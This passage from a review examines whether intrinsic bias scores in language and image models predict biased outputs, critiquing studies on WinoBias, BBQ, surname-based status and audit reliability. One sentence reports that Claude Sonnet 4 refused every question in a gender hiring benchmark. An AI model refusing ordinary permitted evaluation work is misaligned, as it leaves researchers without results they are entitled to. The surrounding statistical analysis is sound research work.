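They also report that larger models propagate more bias, because the larger CLIP model often had higher correlations than the smaller one (0.88 against 0.80 in one baseline). Two sizes of one model are too few to establish a trend. A higher correlation also means only that the search follows the score more closely, which could be true even if its results were less skewed overall.

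### The same question in two formats

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, found even higher correlations in four language models. They used WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun, such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients". The task is to identify whom the pronoun refers to. The grammar determines the answer in half of the sentences and allows either answer in the rest.

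The team's intrinsic measure used token probabilities rather than embeddings. They compared the probabilities the model assigned to each of the two occupations as the next words, then asked the model the same question as a multiple-choice prompt. In both formats, an occupation's bias was the rate at which the model chose it with a male pronoun minus the rate with a female pronoun. If a model picks "mechanic" 80% of the time with "he" and 30% with "she", the bias is 50 percentage points.

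| Model | Average bias, token probabilities (%) | Average bias, zero-shot prompt (%) | Correlation across occupations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.87 | 27.79 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3 70B | 21.96 | 9.88 | 0.94 |
| Falcon 40B | 29.46 | 28.23 | 0.97 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.06 | 27.79 | 0.98 |

(The paper gives identical zero-shot results for Mistral and Llama 3 8B in every column, including accuracy, so one set is probably a copying error.)

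Llama 3 70B's average bias fell by more than half, yet the correlation stayed at 0.94, because a correlation does not measure the overall size of the gaps.

The smaller model, Llama 3 8B, became less biased only in the sentences with a right answer. Its bias there fell from 27.7% to 7.3% as its accuracy rose from 81% to 95%. A model that always answers correctly can't show any bias on those sentences. In the ambiguous sentences, where a stereotype can decide the answer, its bias rose slightly, from 46.0% to 48.7%, while Llama 3 70B's fell from 38.4% to 17.1%.

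The objection to the search experiment applies here in a milder form, since both measurements used the same model, sentences and formula. Sivakumar's team chose a common formula because they suspect that mismatched measures caused some of the weak correlations in earlier studies of fine-tuning. That concern is reasonable, but with so much shared, the "downstream task" is little more than the original test with answer options added.

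They tested Llama 3 8B for other kinds of bias on BBQ-lite, a version of the BBQ benchmark, whose questions invite stereotyped answers. With a zero-shot prompt, the correlation between the two formats was 0.99 for socioeconomic status, 0.98 for age, 0.81 for physical appearance, 0.69 for religion, 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality.

The correlation for age is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The team calculated each correlation across the groups in a category, with five runs per group, and age has only two groups, old and not old. With two groups, the correlation will be close to 1 whenever the same group scores clearly higher in both formats. Nationality is a harder test because it has more groups to put in order. The team reported only statistically significant correlations, so 0.42 may not be the weakest they found.

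### How much a prompt can change

Prompting can give a model new information without adding training data. Sivakumar's team gave Llama 3 8B up to 100 worked examples before each question. The most effective set, in which the answers went against stereotypes and the most biased occupations appeared most often, cut the average bias from 27.8% to 15.1%, but no set brought the correlation below 0.90.

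Adding one sentence before each question had a larger effect. The sentence was a false generalisation that reversed the stereotype, such as a claim that all flutists are men and all drummers are women. It changed the correlation from 0.98 to −0.62 in Llama 3 8B and from 0.94 to −0.80 in Llama 3 70B. Irrelevant sentences, such as one stating that all people are alive, had almost no effect.

A model with a negative correlation can still be biased. Llama 3 70B's average bias rose from 9.9% to 29.0% because the model now favoured the opposite stereotypes. Falcon's correlation fell only to 0.87. The high correlations therefore apply to prompts that don't contradict the stereotype, and prompts that do can reverse the correlation in some models.

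The team also tried to find the cause inside Mistral. They identified the ten attention heads (components that pass information between words) whose activity differed most between stereotypical and other pronouns, and replaced the heads' outputs with average values. Bias in the token probabilities fell from 34.1% to 27.0%. They did not measure bias in the prompted answers after this change, so the experiment doesn't show whether reducing bias in the probabilities also reduces it in the answers.

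### Strong associations, nearly equal decisions

In Chile, some surnames are closely associated with the upper class. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) used ten of them to test whether eight recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, favour people whose names suggest high status. The test also included ten common surnames and ten rare ones. The rare surnames were a control, because a model might react to an elite surname merely because it is unusual.

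In the test of association, the model received a surname and had to divide 100 points among several levels of university prestige, or among types of secondary school. Gemini gave 62.1 more points to high-status outcomes for elite surnames than for common ones. GPT-5.4 Nano had the smallest difference, 6.0 points, which was the only one that wasn't statistically significant.

To test decisions, the models scored 192 invented profiles of people seeking academic places, jobs, research fellowships or legal aid. Each model scored every profile with an elite surname, with a common one and with no name, while the evidence stayed the same. Including the tests of association and some variants, the models gave 8,256 responses.

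Despite the large associations, scores barely differed between elite and common names. The difference was 0.01 points for Gemini and 0.05 for Claude. X used a threshold set in advance, counting any effect smaller than 0.10 standard deviations as negligible, and five of the eight models had effects that tested as negligible. The estimates for the two GPT models were too imprecise to tell, and Llama 4 Maverick gave elite names a small advantage of 0.095 standard deviations.

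Association and decision effects had a correlation of 0.201 across the eight models, and 0.065 across 80 combinations of a model and a pair of surnames. The first figure is nearly uninformative, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79. It is also based on effects measured in raw points, and becomes −0.19 if we use the paper's standardised effects instead. When nearly all the decision effects are close to zero, the differences between them are mostly noise, which no score could predict. The individual results for Gemini and Claude are better evidence that a model can have a strong association that doesn't affect its decisions.

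The design may also have made fair decisions easy. Every profile contained four kinds of relevant evidence, and most of the prompts specified how to weigh them. Removing the weights produced no significant effect either, after correction for the number of tests. But the models still scored one person at a time, and *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) found that GPT-4 was less likely to make biased decisions when it didn't have to compare people. A choice between two equally qualified applicants might have given the surnames more influence. That paper also found that associations elicited by prompts predicted decisions better than associations in embeddings. X's measure also used prompts, so the choice of measure doesn't easily explain the weak result.

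X planned to repeat the runs and try the prompts in an English-language context, but cancelled both when spending passed a preset limit of $6.75.

The mismatch can also go the other way, with a low score on direct questions but strong stereotypes elsewhere. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025), models showed little bias when asked directly about social groups, but large differences when they played characters from those groups. For example, most of the Asian characters declined to join a protest, while most of the Black and Native American characters took part. This doesn't contradict the surname results, because playing a member of a group is a different task from judging one.

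### Short tests and longer texts

For years, developers have used short bias tests to compare models. Google and Anthropic both reported BBQ results for models they released in 2023. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) asked whether the model that scores best on such tests also writes the least biased text. They compared three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Flan-PaLM, all now several generations old.

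One of the short tests gave the models an unfinished phrase such as "accountant is" and added up the probabilities of male and female next words. Another used WinoBias. In the more realistic tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, descriptions of imaginary users of a product, and practice paragraphs for people learning English. The team covered 40 occupations, generated 30 or 64 texts for each, and classified every text by whether most of its pronouns were male or female.

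They scored the results by average distance from an even split, overall tilt toward men, and agreement with occupational stereotypes. In the short tests, Llama 2 13B was the least biased of the three Llama models on all three scores. Applying the same scores to the three longer tasks gave nine comparisons, and the 13B model was the least biased in only two of them, while picking a model at random would have been right in three on average.

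Sampling noise inflated one of the scores, the average distance from an even split. With 30 texts per occupation, even a perfectly balanced model would have an average gap of about 15 percentage points between its shares of male and female texts. The short test uses the probabilities directly, so it doesn't have this problem.

The published version of the study, by Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), extended the comparison to nine models, including GPT-4 and Mixtral, and kept only the next-word test. Again, this test did not correlate significantly with the longer tasks and was no better than chance at identifying the least biased model. With nine models, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship.

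The three realistic tasks barely agreed with one another, which is a more serious problem for short tests because no single score could have predicted all of them. Differences between the prompts may explain part of the disagreement. The prompt for imaginary users asked the model to state the person's gender, the one for language learners asked for many pronouns, and the bedtime stories were about children. Lum's team conclude that developers should test the particular use they have in mind, and they caution that their own tasks are not validated for choosing a model either.

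### Biased explanations and wrong answers

A model's written reasoning may also predict whether its answers are biased. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) had five small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, answer the 58,492 questions in BBQ and explain their choices. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, labelled each explanation as biased or unbiased. The team correlated these labels with whether the answer was biased, separately for each model and for 11 kinds of bias.

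All the correlations were below 0.6. For age, nationality and socioeconomic status, they were between about 0.30 and 0.56 in every model. For religion, they were not significant in three of the five models. Rajwal's team conclude that models that make biased decisions don't always have biased thoughts.

These numbers may not measure the influence of reasoning on answers. The prompt asked for the answer before the explanation, so a model that followed this order answered before it wrote any reasoning. The team also counted every wrong answer as biased, including those that went against the stereotype. And a correlation between two yes-or-no labels can reach 1 only if both labels are equally common, so a value of 0.5 can be close to the maximum. For example, if 10% of explanations are biased and 30% of answers are wrong, the correlation is only 0.51 even when every biased explanation comes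 with a wrong answer.

In another experiment, the team put an explanation into the prompt before the model answered, so the explanation could affect the answer. Unbiased explanations generally improved the answers and biased ones made them worse. But many explanations probably reveal the answer they were written to justify, in which case the model may have copied it.

Asking for reasoning doesn't reliably reduce bias. In Rajwal's study, it reduced bias in some models and increased it in others. When Sivakumar's team had Llama 3 8B reason step by step before answering, its average bias was 34.4%, up from 27.8% without the reasoning, and the correlation with the token probabilities was still 0.98. Their text describes step-by-step reasoning as the fairest kind of prompt, but their table contradicts this. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*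 (2026) compared word-association scores with reasoning switched on and off and, as its title indicates, found a reduction only in some cases.

### What goes with a high correlation

The five main studies differ in what they used as the score, what they counted as behaviour and what each data point represented.

| Study | Score | Behaviour | Each data point | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
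| Sivakumar and colleagues, WinoBias | Token probabilities | Multiple-choice answers to the same questions | An occupation | 0.94 or higher |
| Ghate and colleagues | Similarity of embeddings | Search by the same similarity | An image or sentence | 0.83 on average |
| Rajwal and colleagues | Label of an explanation | Right or wrong answer | One question | Below 0.6 |
| X | Points for social status | Scores for profiles | A model | 0.20 |
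| Lum and colleagues | Next-word probabilities | Three kinds of longer text | A model | None significant |

The two highest correlations come from studies in which the score and the task share most of their material. This overlap doesn't guarantee a high correlation. Sivakumar's team also used a shared measure for nationality and found a correlation of 0.42.

Whether each data point is an occupation or a model may matter just as much. Almost any language model associates nurses with women more than it does carpenters, so two measures of the same model will easily rank the occupations in the same order. A developer choosing between models needs to know which one is more biased, and that is harder to predict. In Sivakumar's own results, Falcon's bias was about seven points lower than Llama 3 8B's when measured by token probability, but the two were practically equal when prompted.

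Averaging also raises correlations, because it removes noise. Each occupation in WinoBias appears in an average of about 158 sentences, whereas Rajwal's team correlated labels for single answers. The amount of evidence in the task matters too. A clear right answer or a detailed profile leaves less room for a stereotype to affect the answer, so even a strong association may have little effect.

Whether a score comes from embeddings or from output explains less of the pattern. X and Lum's team used prompted answers or token probabilities, which are closer to behaviour than embeddings are, and still found little relationship. But these studies differ in so many ways that we can't tell how much each feature contributes. Lum's data could help separate two of these features. If the short test and the bedtime stories rank the occupations similarly within each model but rank the models differently,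 the choice of occupations or models as data points would explain much of the gap between Lum's results and Sivakumar's.

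## Why measures at different levels disagree

A score based on a model's representations may disagree with a measure of its output for several reasons. Researchers may be comparing models instead of occupations, the two measures may concern different biases, noise may hide the link between them, or something between the representation and the output may change the skew. Several of these explanations can apply at once, but each predicts something different, so researchers can test them separately.

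### Measures of different biases

Two scores for "gender bias" can measure largely different things. When Goldfarb-Tarrant's team compared the WEAT with bias in coreference systems, their WEAT word lists mostly covered careers, families and school subjects, while the coreference test covered occupations. An embedding could link maths with men without linking physicians with men.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the English experiments using the same stereotypically male and female occupations in the WEAT as in WinoBias, the coreference test. They created 45 sets of embeddings with different amounts of bias and trained a coreference system on each. The WEAT's correlation with bias in these systems was between 0.83 and 0.91. With the original word lists, it was between −0.22 and 0.11.

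The score's word list doesn't explain all of this difference, because the researchers also used each list to choose which associations to strengthen or weaken. With the original lists, they changed the links between gender and subjects such as maths, and those changes were unlikely to affect bias about occupations. Calculating both versions of the WEAT on the same embeddings would show how much the word list alone affects the score. Still, the matched experiment is good evidence that changing occupational associations in word embeddings changes coreference bias, and that the WEAT can track the change.

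Matching the words helped much less with hate speech detection, where the correlations were between −0.23 and 0.33. Katô and Miyao suggest that coreference resembles the WEAT because both link an occupation to a gendered word, whereas a hateful word doesn't always make a tweet hateful. A stronger association can also raise recall but lower precision, because a detector that flags more tweets about a group will catch more real hate speech but also flag more harmless tweets. All eight correlations between the matched WEAT and the gaps in precision or recall had the expected sign, but only one was statistically significant, so there may be a weak link.

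Cao and colleagues also matched their measures in several ways, with mixed results. Using toxic and non-toxic words in the embedding score raised its correlation with gender bias in the toxicity of generated text from 0.21 to 0.91, but the correlation for race stayed at 0.41. In a comparison of two stereotype measures, the correlation rose from −0.18 to 0.08 when both covered the same four racial groups, and from −0.18 to 0.02 when their sentences came from the same source. Only 12 of the 19 models were suitable for generating text, so these small changes could easily be due to chance.

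The texts used to calculate a measure matter even if the concept and groups are the same. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) studied models that had learned to predict occupations from biographies, some of them after different debiasing treatments. Their intrinsic score measured how easily a probe could extract gender from a model's representations. The score accounted for 57% of the variation in one measure of bias in the models' predictions when it was calculated on the biographies (r² = 0.567), but only 2.5% when it was calculated on WinoBias sentences (r² = 0.025). Fine-tuning may have affected how the models represented biographies differently from how they represented other sentences.

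The mix of people in the test data can reverse a result. In the original biographies, the classifier's precision favoured women more in occupations with more women (a correlation of 0.71). Orgad and Belinkov then removed biographies from the test data until each occupation had equal numbers of men and women, and the correlation for the same classifier became −0.89.

An invented example shows how measures at different levels can disagree. Suppose a classifier is tested on 100 female nurses, 100 male nurses, 100 women in other jobs and 100 men in other jobs. It recognises 90% of the female nurses and 60% of the male nurses, and it mislabels as nurses 10% of the women and 5% of the men in other jobs.

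| Nurses in the test data | Precision for women | Precision for men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90 women, 10 men | 81 of 91 = 89% | 6 of 11 = 55% |
| 50 women, 50 men | 45 of 55 = 82% | 30 of 35 = 86% |

The classifier's error rates are the same in both rows, but its precision is higher for women in one and for men in the other. To test whether mismatched measures explain a disagreement, researchers should therefore keep the models fixed and match the words, groups and texts one at a time.

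### Correlation and level

A correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, whatever their average size. Bland and Altman warned in *Statistical Methods for Assessing Agreement Between Two Methods of Clinical Measurement* that this makes it misleading as a test of whether a new medical measurement can replace an old one. It is equally misleading when used to test for bias amplification. In this invented example, two models learn from the same data, and an association score measures how strongly their shared text encoder links each occupation with men.

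| Occupation | Association with men | Women in training data | Women in model A's output | Women in model B's output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lawyer | 0.2 | 40% | 30% | 45% |
| Surgeon | 0.4 | 30% | 15% | 40% |
| Mechanic | 0.6 | 20% | 0% | 35% |
| Average distance from an even split | – | 20 points | 35 points | 10 points |

Both models' outputs correlate perfectly with the training data, although model A amplifies the skew and model B halves it. The association score also correlates perfectly (−1) with the share of women in the training data and in each model's outputs. It correctly predicts which occupations have the fewest women, but it can't show whether a model amplifies bias. Mechanics have the same score of 0.6 in both cases, yet their share of women falls by 20 points in model A and rises by 15 points in model B.

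A fitted line contains more information than a correlation. If T is the training share and G the generated share, both in percent, we can write

G − 50 = b(T − 50) + c

b measures how much the model increases or reduces the differences in the data, and c measures an overall shift toward women or men. In model A, b is 1.5 and c is −5, so the model exaggerates the existing skew and shifts every occupation five points toward men. In model B, b is 0.5 and c is 0.

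Researchers who have training shares can test for amplification by reporting b and c along with the correlation. The shares need to be accurate, because random errors in T flatten the line. If errors account for 20% of the variation in the measured shares, a true b of 1.2 will appear as 0.96, and amplification will look like a slight reduction in bias.

Two measures can also put real models in a similar order but disagree on the level of bias. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) reports ten tests of occupational gender bias on ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. On average, the models leaned toward male stereotypes in a coreference test based on WinoBias (a score of +0.27) but favoured women in a hiring test that forced a choice between equal candidates (−0.37). Yet the published scores have a correlation of 0.54 across the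 nine models given both tests. Models that leaned more toward men in the first test tended to favour women less in the second, although nine models are too few to rule out chance.

### Links hidden by noise

Random measurement errors make a correlation look weaker than it is. The size of the effect depends on each measure's reliability, the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences. According to a formula that *A standard for test reliability in group research* credits to Spearman,

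observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

If the true correlation is 0.8 and the reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.6, the observed correlation will be about 0.44 on average.

Reliability depends on what researchers compare. Suppose the measured share of women in a model's output has an error with a standard deviation of five percentage points. If the true shares vary between occupations with a standard deviation of 20 points, the reliability is 20²/(20² + 5²) = 0.94. If the true shares for a single occupation vary between models with a standard deviation of only five points, the reliability is 5²/(5² + 5²) = 0.5. The same test can therefore rank occupations well but models poorly. This could explain part of the gap between Sivakumar's results and Lum's.

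Guey and colleagues estimated reliability by splitting each test's questions in half and checking whether both halves ranked the models similarly. The coreference and hiring tests were the most reliable, at 0.57 and 0.56, while a survey of opinions about work scored only 0.04. On BBQ, almost every answer was neutral, so there was little difference to measure. Eight of the ten tests detected bias, but their rankings of the models agreed no better than chance.

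To find out whether the models were too similar to rank, the team added six weaker ones. Reliability rose from 0.39 to 0.71 for a test based on invented personas, from 0.11 to 0.22 for BiasLab (which tests agreement with paired statements), and from 0.04 to 0.13 for the opinion survey. The rankings from the different tests still didn't agree, and the team concluded that the tests probably measure different things.

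The formula shows why this evidence is weak. With reliabilities of 0.22 and 0.13, even a perfect true correlation between BiasLab and the survey would appear as 0.17. For the persona test and BiasLab, it would appear as 0.40. The team also argue that noise can't explain why some kinds of test lean toward men and others toward women. That is a good reason to think the tests differ in average score, but it doesn't show that they would rank the models differently. The coreference and hiring tests lean in opposite directions, yet their correlation of 0.54 is close to the 0.56 expected if they ranked the models identically apart from noise. This is only one pair of tests, though it is the least noisy pair.

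Dividing the observed correlation by the square root in the formula gives an estimate of the true correlation, but psychologists who have tried this with reaction-time tests have found the estimates unstable when reliability is low. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* (Rouder, Kumar and Haaf, 2023) reports simulations of such tests with a true correlation of 0.80. The corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and about 10% were above 1, which is impossible for a correlation.

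A better remedy is to ask each model more questions, which raises the reliability of the test. Adding models to a study only narrows the margin of error around a value that is still too low. Guey and colleagues estimate that a reliability of 0.8 would take about 38 questions instead of 12 for the hiring test, 248 instead of 40 for the persona test, and 1,000 instead of 32 for BiasLab. If two tests still disagree with the added questions, noise is a much less likely explanation.

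Noise can't explain some disagreements between embedding bias scores. In *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) trained each of their embedding models 32 times, changing only the random seed. Most words' bias scores were fairly consistent across seeds. But three scoring formulas often disagreed about the same word when the team varied the pair of gendered words, such as "father" and "mother". One formula compares cosine similarities, another also depends on the length of the word's embedding, and the third counts male- and female-leaning words among its 100 nearest neighbours. Words' average scores over the pairs still correlated at 0.84 to 0.92 between formulas. The formulas therefore agreed much better on which words were biased than on how a word's score varied from pair to pair.

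Delobelle and colleagues found that supposedly neutral sentences gave inconsistent bias scores for BERT. When they put gendered words into sentences such as "There is the ..." and "The ... is there", the scores had a slight negative correlation. However, they compared the scores across random selections from the same list of occupations. The real differences between those selections may have been small, which would lower the correlations even if the sentences measured the same thing.

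The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are independent. If they aren't, for example because CLIP both supplies the embedding score and labels the images, the correlation may be too high.

### From representation to output

A model may contain information that has no effect on its output, or react strongly to a very small difference. In a simplified model, let s be how far the representation of an occupation leans toward men, and k how strongly the rest of the system reacts to that lean. The share of men in the output is then

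1 / (1 + e^(−k × s))

| Lean in the representation (s) | Strength of the reaction (k) | Men in the output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 62% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 62% |
| 0.05 | 60 | 95% |

A score based only on s can't predict how skewed a new system's output will be, because even the largest lean produces balanced output if the system doesn't use it, while a lean a tenth as large can produce output that is almost all men.

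The study of Chilean surnames is good evidence that models can have an association without acting on it, though it measured associations with prompts rather than inside the model. The study also included a version of the association test that let models reply that a surname was not enough to infer status. Four of the eight models gave that reply every time, although three of those four had clearly favoured elite surnames when forced to answer. Gemini 3.6 Flash inferred status from every elite surname and from none of the common ones, yet its decisions hardly differed between the two groups. Even when a model can decline to state an association, its answer may not predict whether it will act on that association.

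A model can also act against the association. When Guey and colleagues extended their tests to social class, the personas the models invented leaned slightly toward class stereotypes. But in forced hiring choices, the models picked the working-class candidate over the elite one in 273 of 278 decisions. This would correspond to a negative k in the formula.

A selection threshold can enlarge a small difference between groups. Suppose two groups' application scores follow the same bell curve, except that one group's average is 0.1 standard deviations higher. X counted effects below this size as negligible. If half of the lower-scoring group passes, about 54% of the other group does. If only 1% of the lower-scoring group passes, about 1.3% of the other group does, so its members are 30% more likely to pass. Whether a bias is negligible therefore depends partly on how selective the decision is.

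Researchers could measure k directly by moving a representation toward "man" or "woman" in small steps and counting the men and women in the output at each step. If the output doesn't change, the system isn't using that information, and if it changes sharply, the system enlarges the difference. They should also move the representation by the same distances in random directions, because any large shift might disrupt the output.

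### What later stages add

A skew can also enter after the representation is built. In one of Katô and Miyao's graphs, coreference systems still scored about 0.1 higher on stereotypical sentences in F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, when the WEAT score was zero. The data used to train the coreference systems could have caused this gap, but the embeddings may also have contained gender information that the WEAT missed. Training the same systems on balanced text would help separate these explanations. If the original training text caused the gap, the gap should shrink on balanced text while the WEAT score stays at zero.

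Like fine-tuning data, sampling settings can change the output. Cao and colleagues had GPT-2 continue five prompts 100 times each and labeled the sentiment with a classifier. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.0 increased the share of negative texts from 4.6% to 15.6%. GPT-2's embeddings were the same at both temperatures, so any score based on them would have been too. The experiment measured overall negativity rather than a gap between groups, but such a gap could grow as negativity rises. If negative texts were 4% of those about one group and 6% of those about another, tripling both rates would widen the gap from two points to six.

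In image models, guidance can have a similar effect on the share of women. To find out which stage adds a skew, researchers can change one stage and keep the others fixed. For example, they could use the same text encoder with two image generators, or the same generator at several guidance strengths.

### Conditions for a sound comparison

To find out whether a text encoder's association scores predict the share of women in generated images, researchers would need to keep six things the same, or as similar as the measurements allow.

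| What to hold fixed | How to do it in this study |
| --- | --- |
| Concept | Use the same list of occupations for the embeddings, training images and generated images. |
| Groups | Compare women and men in all three, and treat unclear or mixed images in the same way. |
| Texts | Calculate embeddings for the kind of prompt used to generate the images, and take training shares from similar captions. |
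| Baseline | Measure every skew relative to the same reference, such as an even split, and compare the generated share with the training share to test for amplification. |
| Sampling settings | Use the same sampler, number of steps and guidance strength for every occupation and model. |
| Unit | Compare occupations within a model or averages across models, and report the two results separately. |

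The choice of baseline can change the conclusion even in a simple experiment. In X's study, Qwen 3.7 Max scored profiles lower with a surname than without a name, by 2.74 points for elite surnames, 3.28 for common ones and 5.81 for rare ones. The model seems to have reacted to the presence of a name rather than to social status, although the elite-surname result alone would look like a penalty for high status.

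Claude Sonnet 4 refused every question in Guey and colleagues' gender hiring test, so the team left the model out of the rankings. They recommend reporting refusals as a separate outcome, because counting them as unbiased answers would improve a model's score for not responding.

Matching the conditions too closely can make the two measurements agree automatically, as may have happened in the image-search study. Researchers can reduce this problem by using different sentences of the same kind for each and by labelling the images with a classifier unrelated to the text encoder.

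Researchers could then fit two formulas on half of the occupations, one using only the training shares and one that also uses the association scores, and use each to predict the share of women in images of the other half. If the second formula's predictions aren't more accurate, the scores don't help to predict amplification, though they may still show which occupations are skewed.
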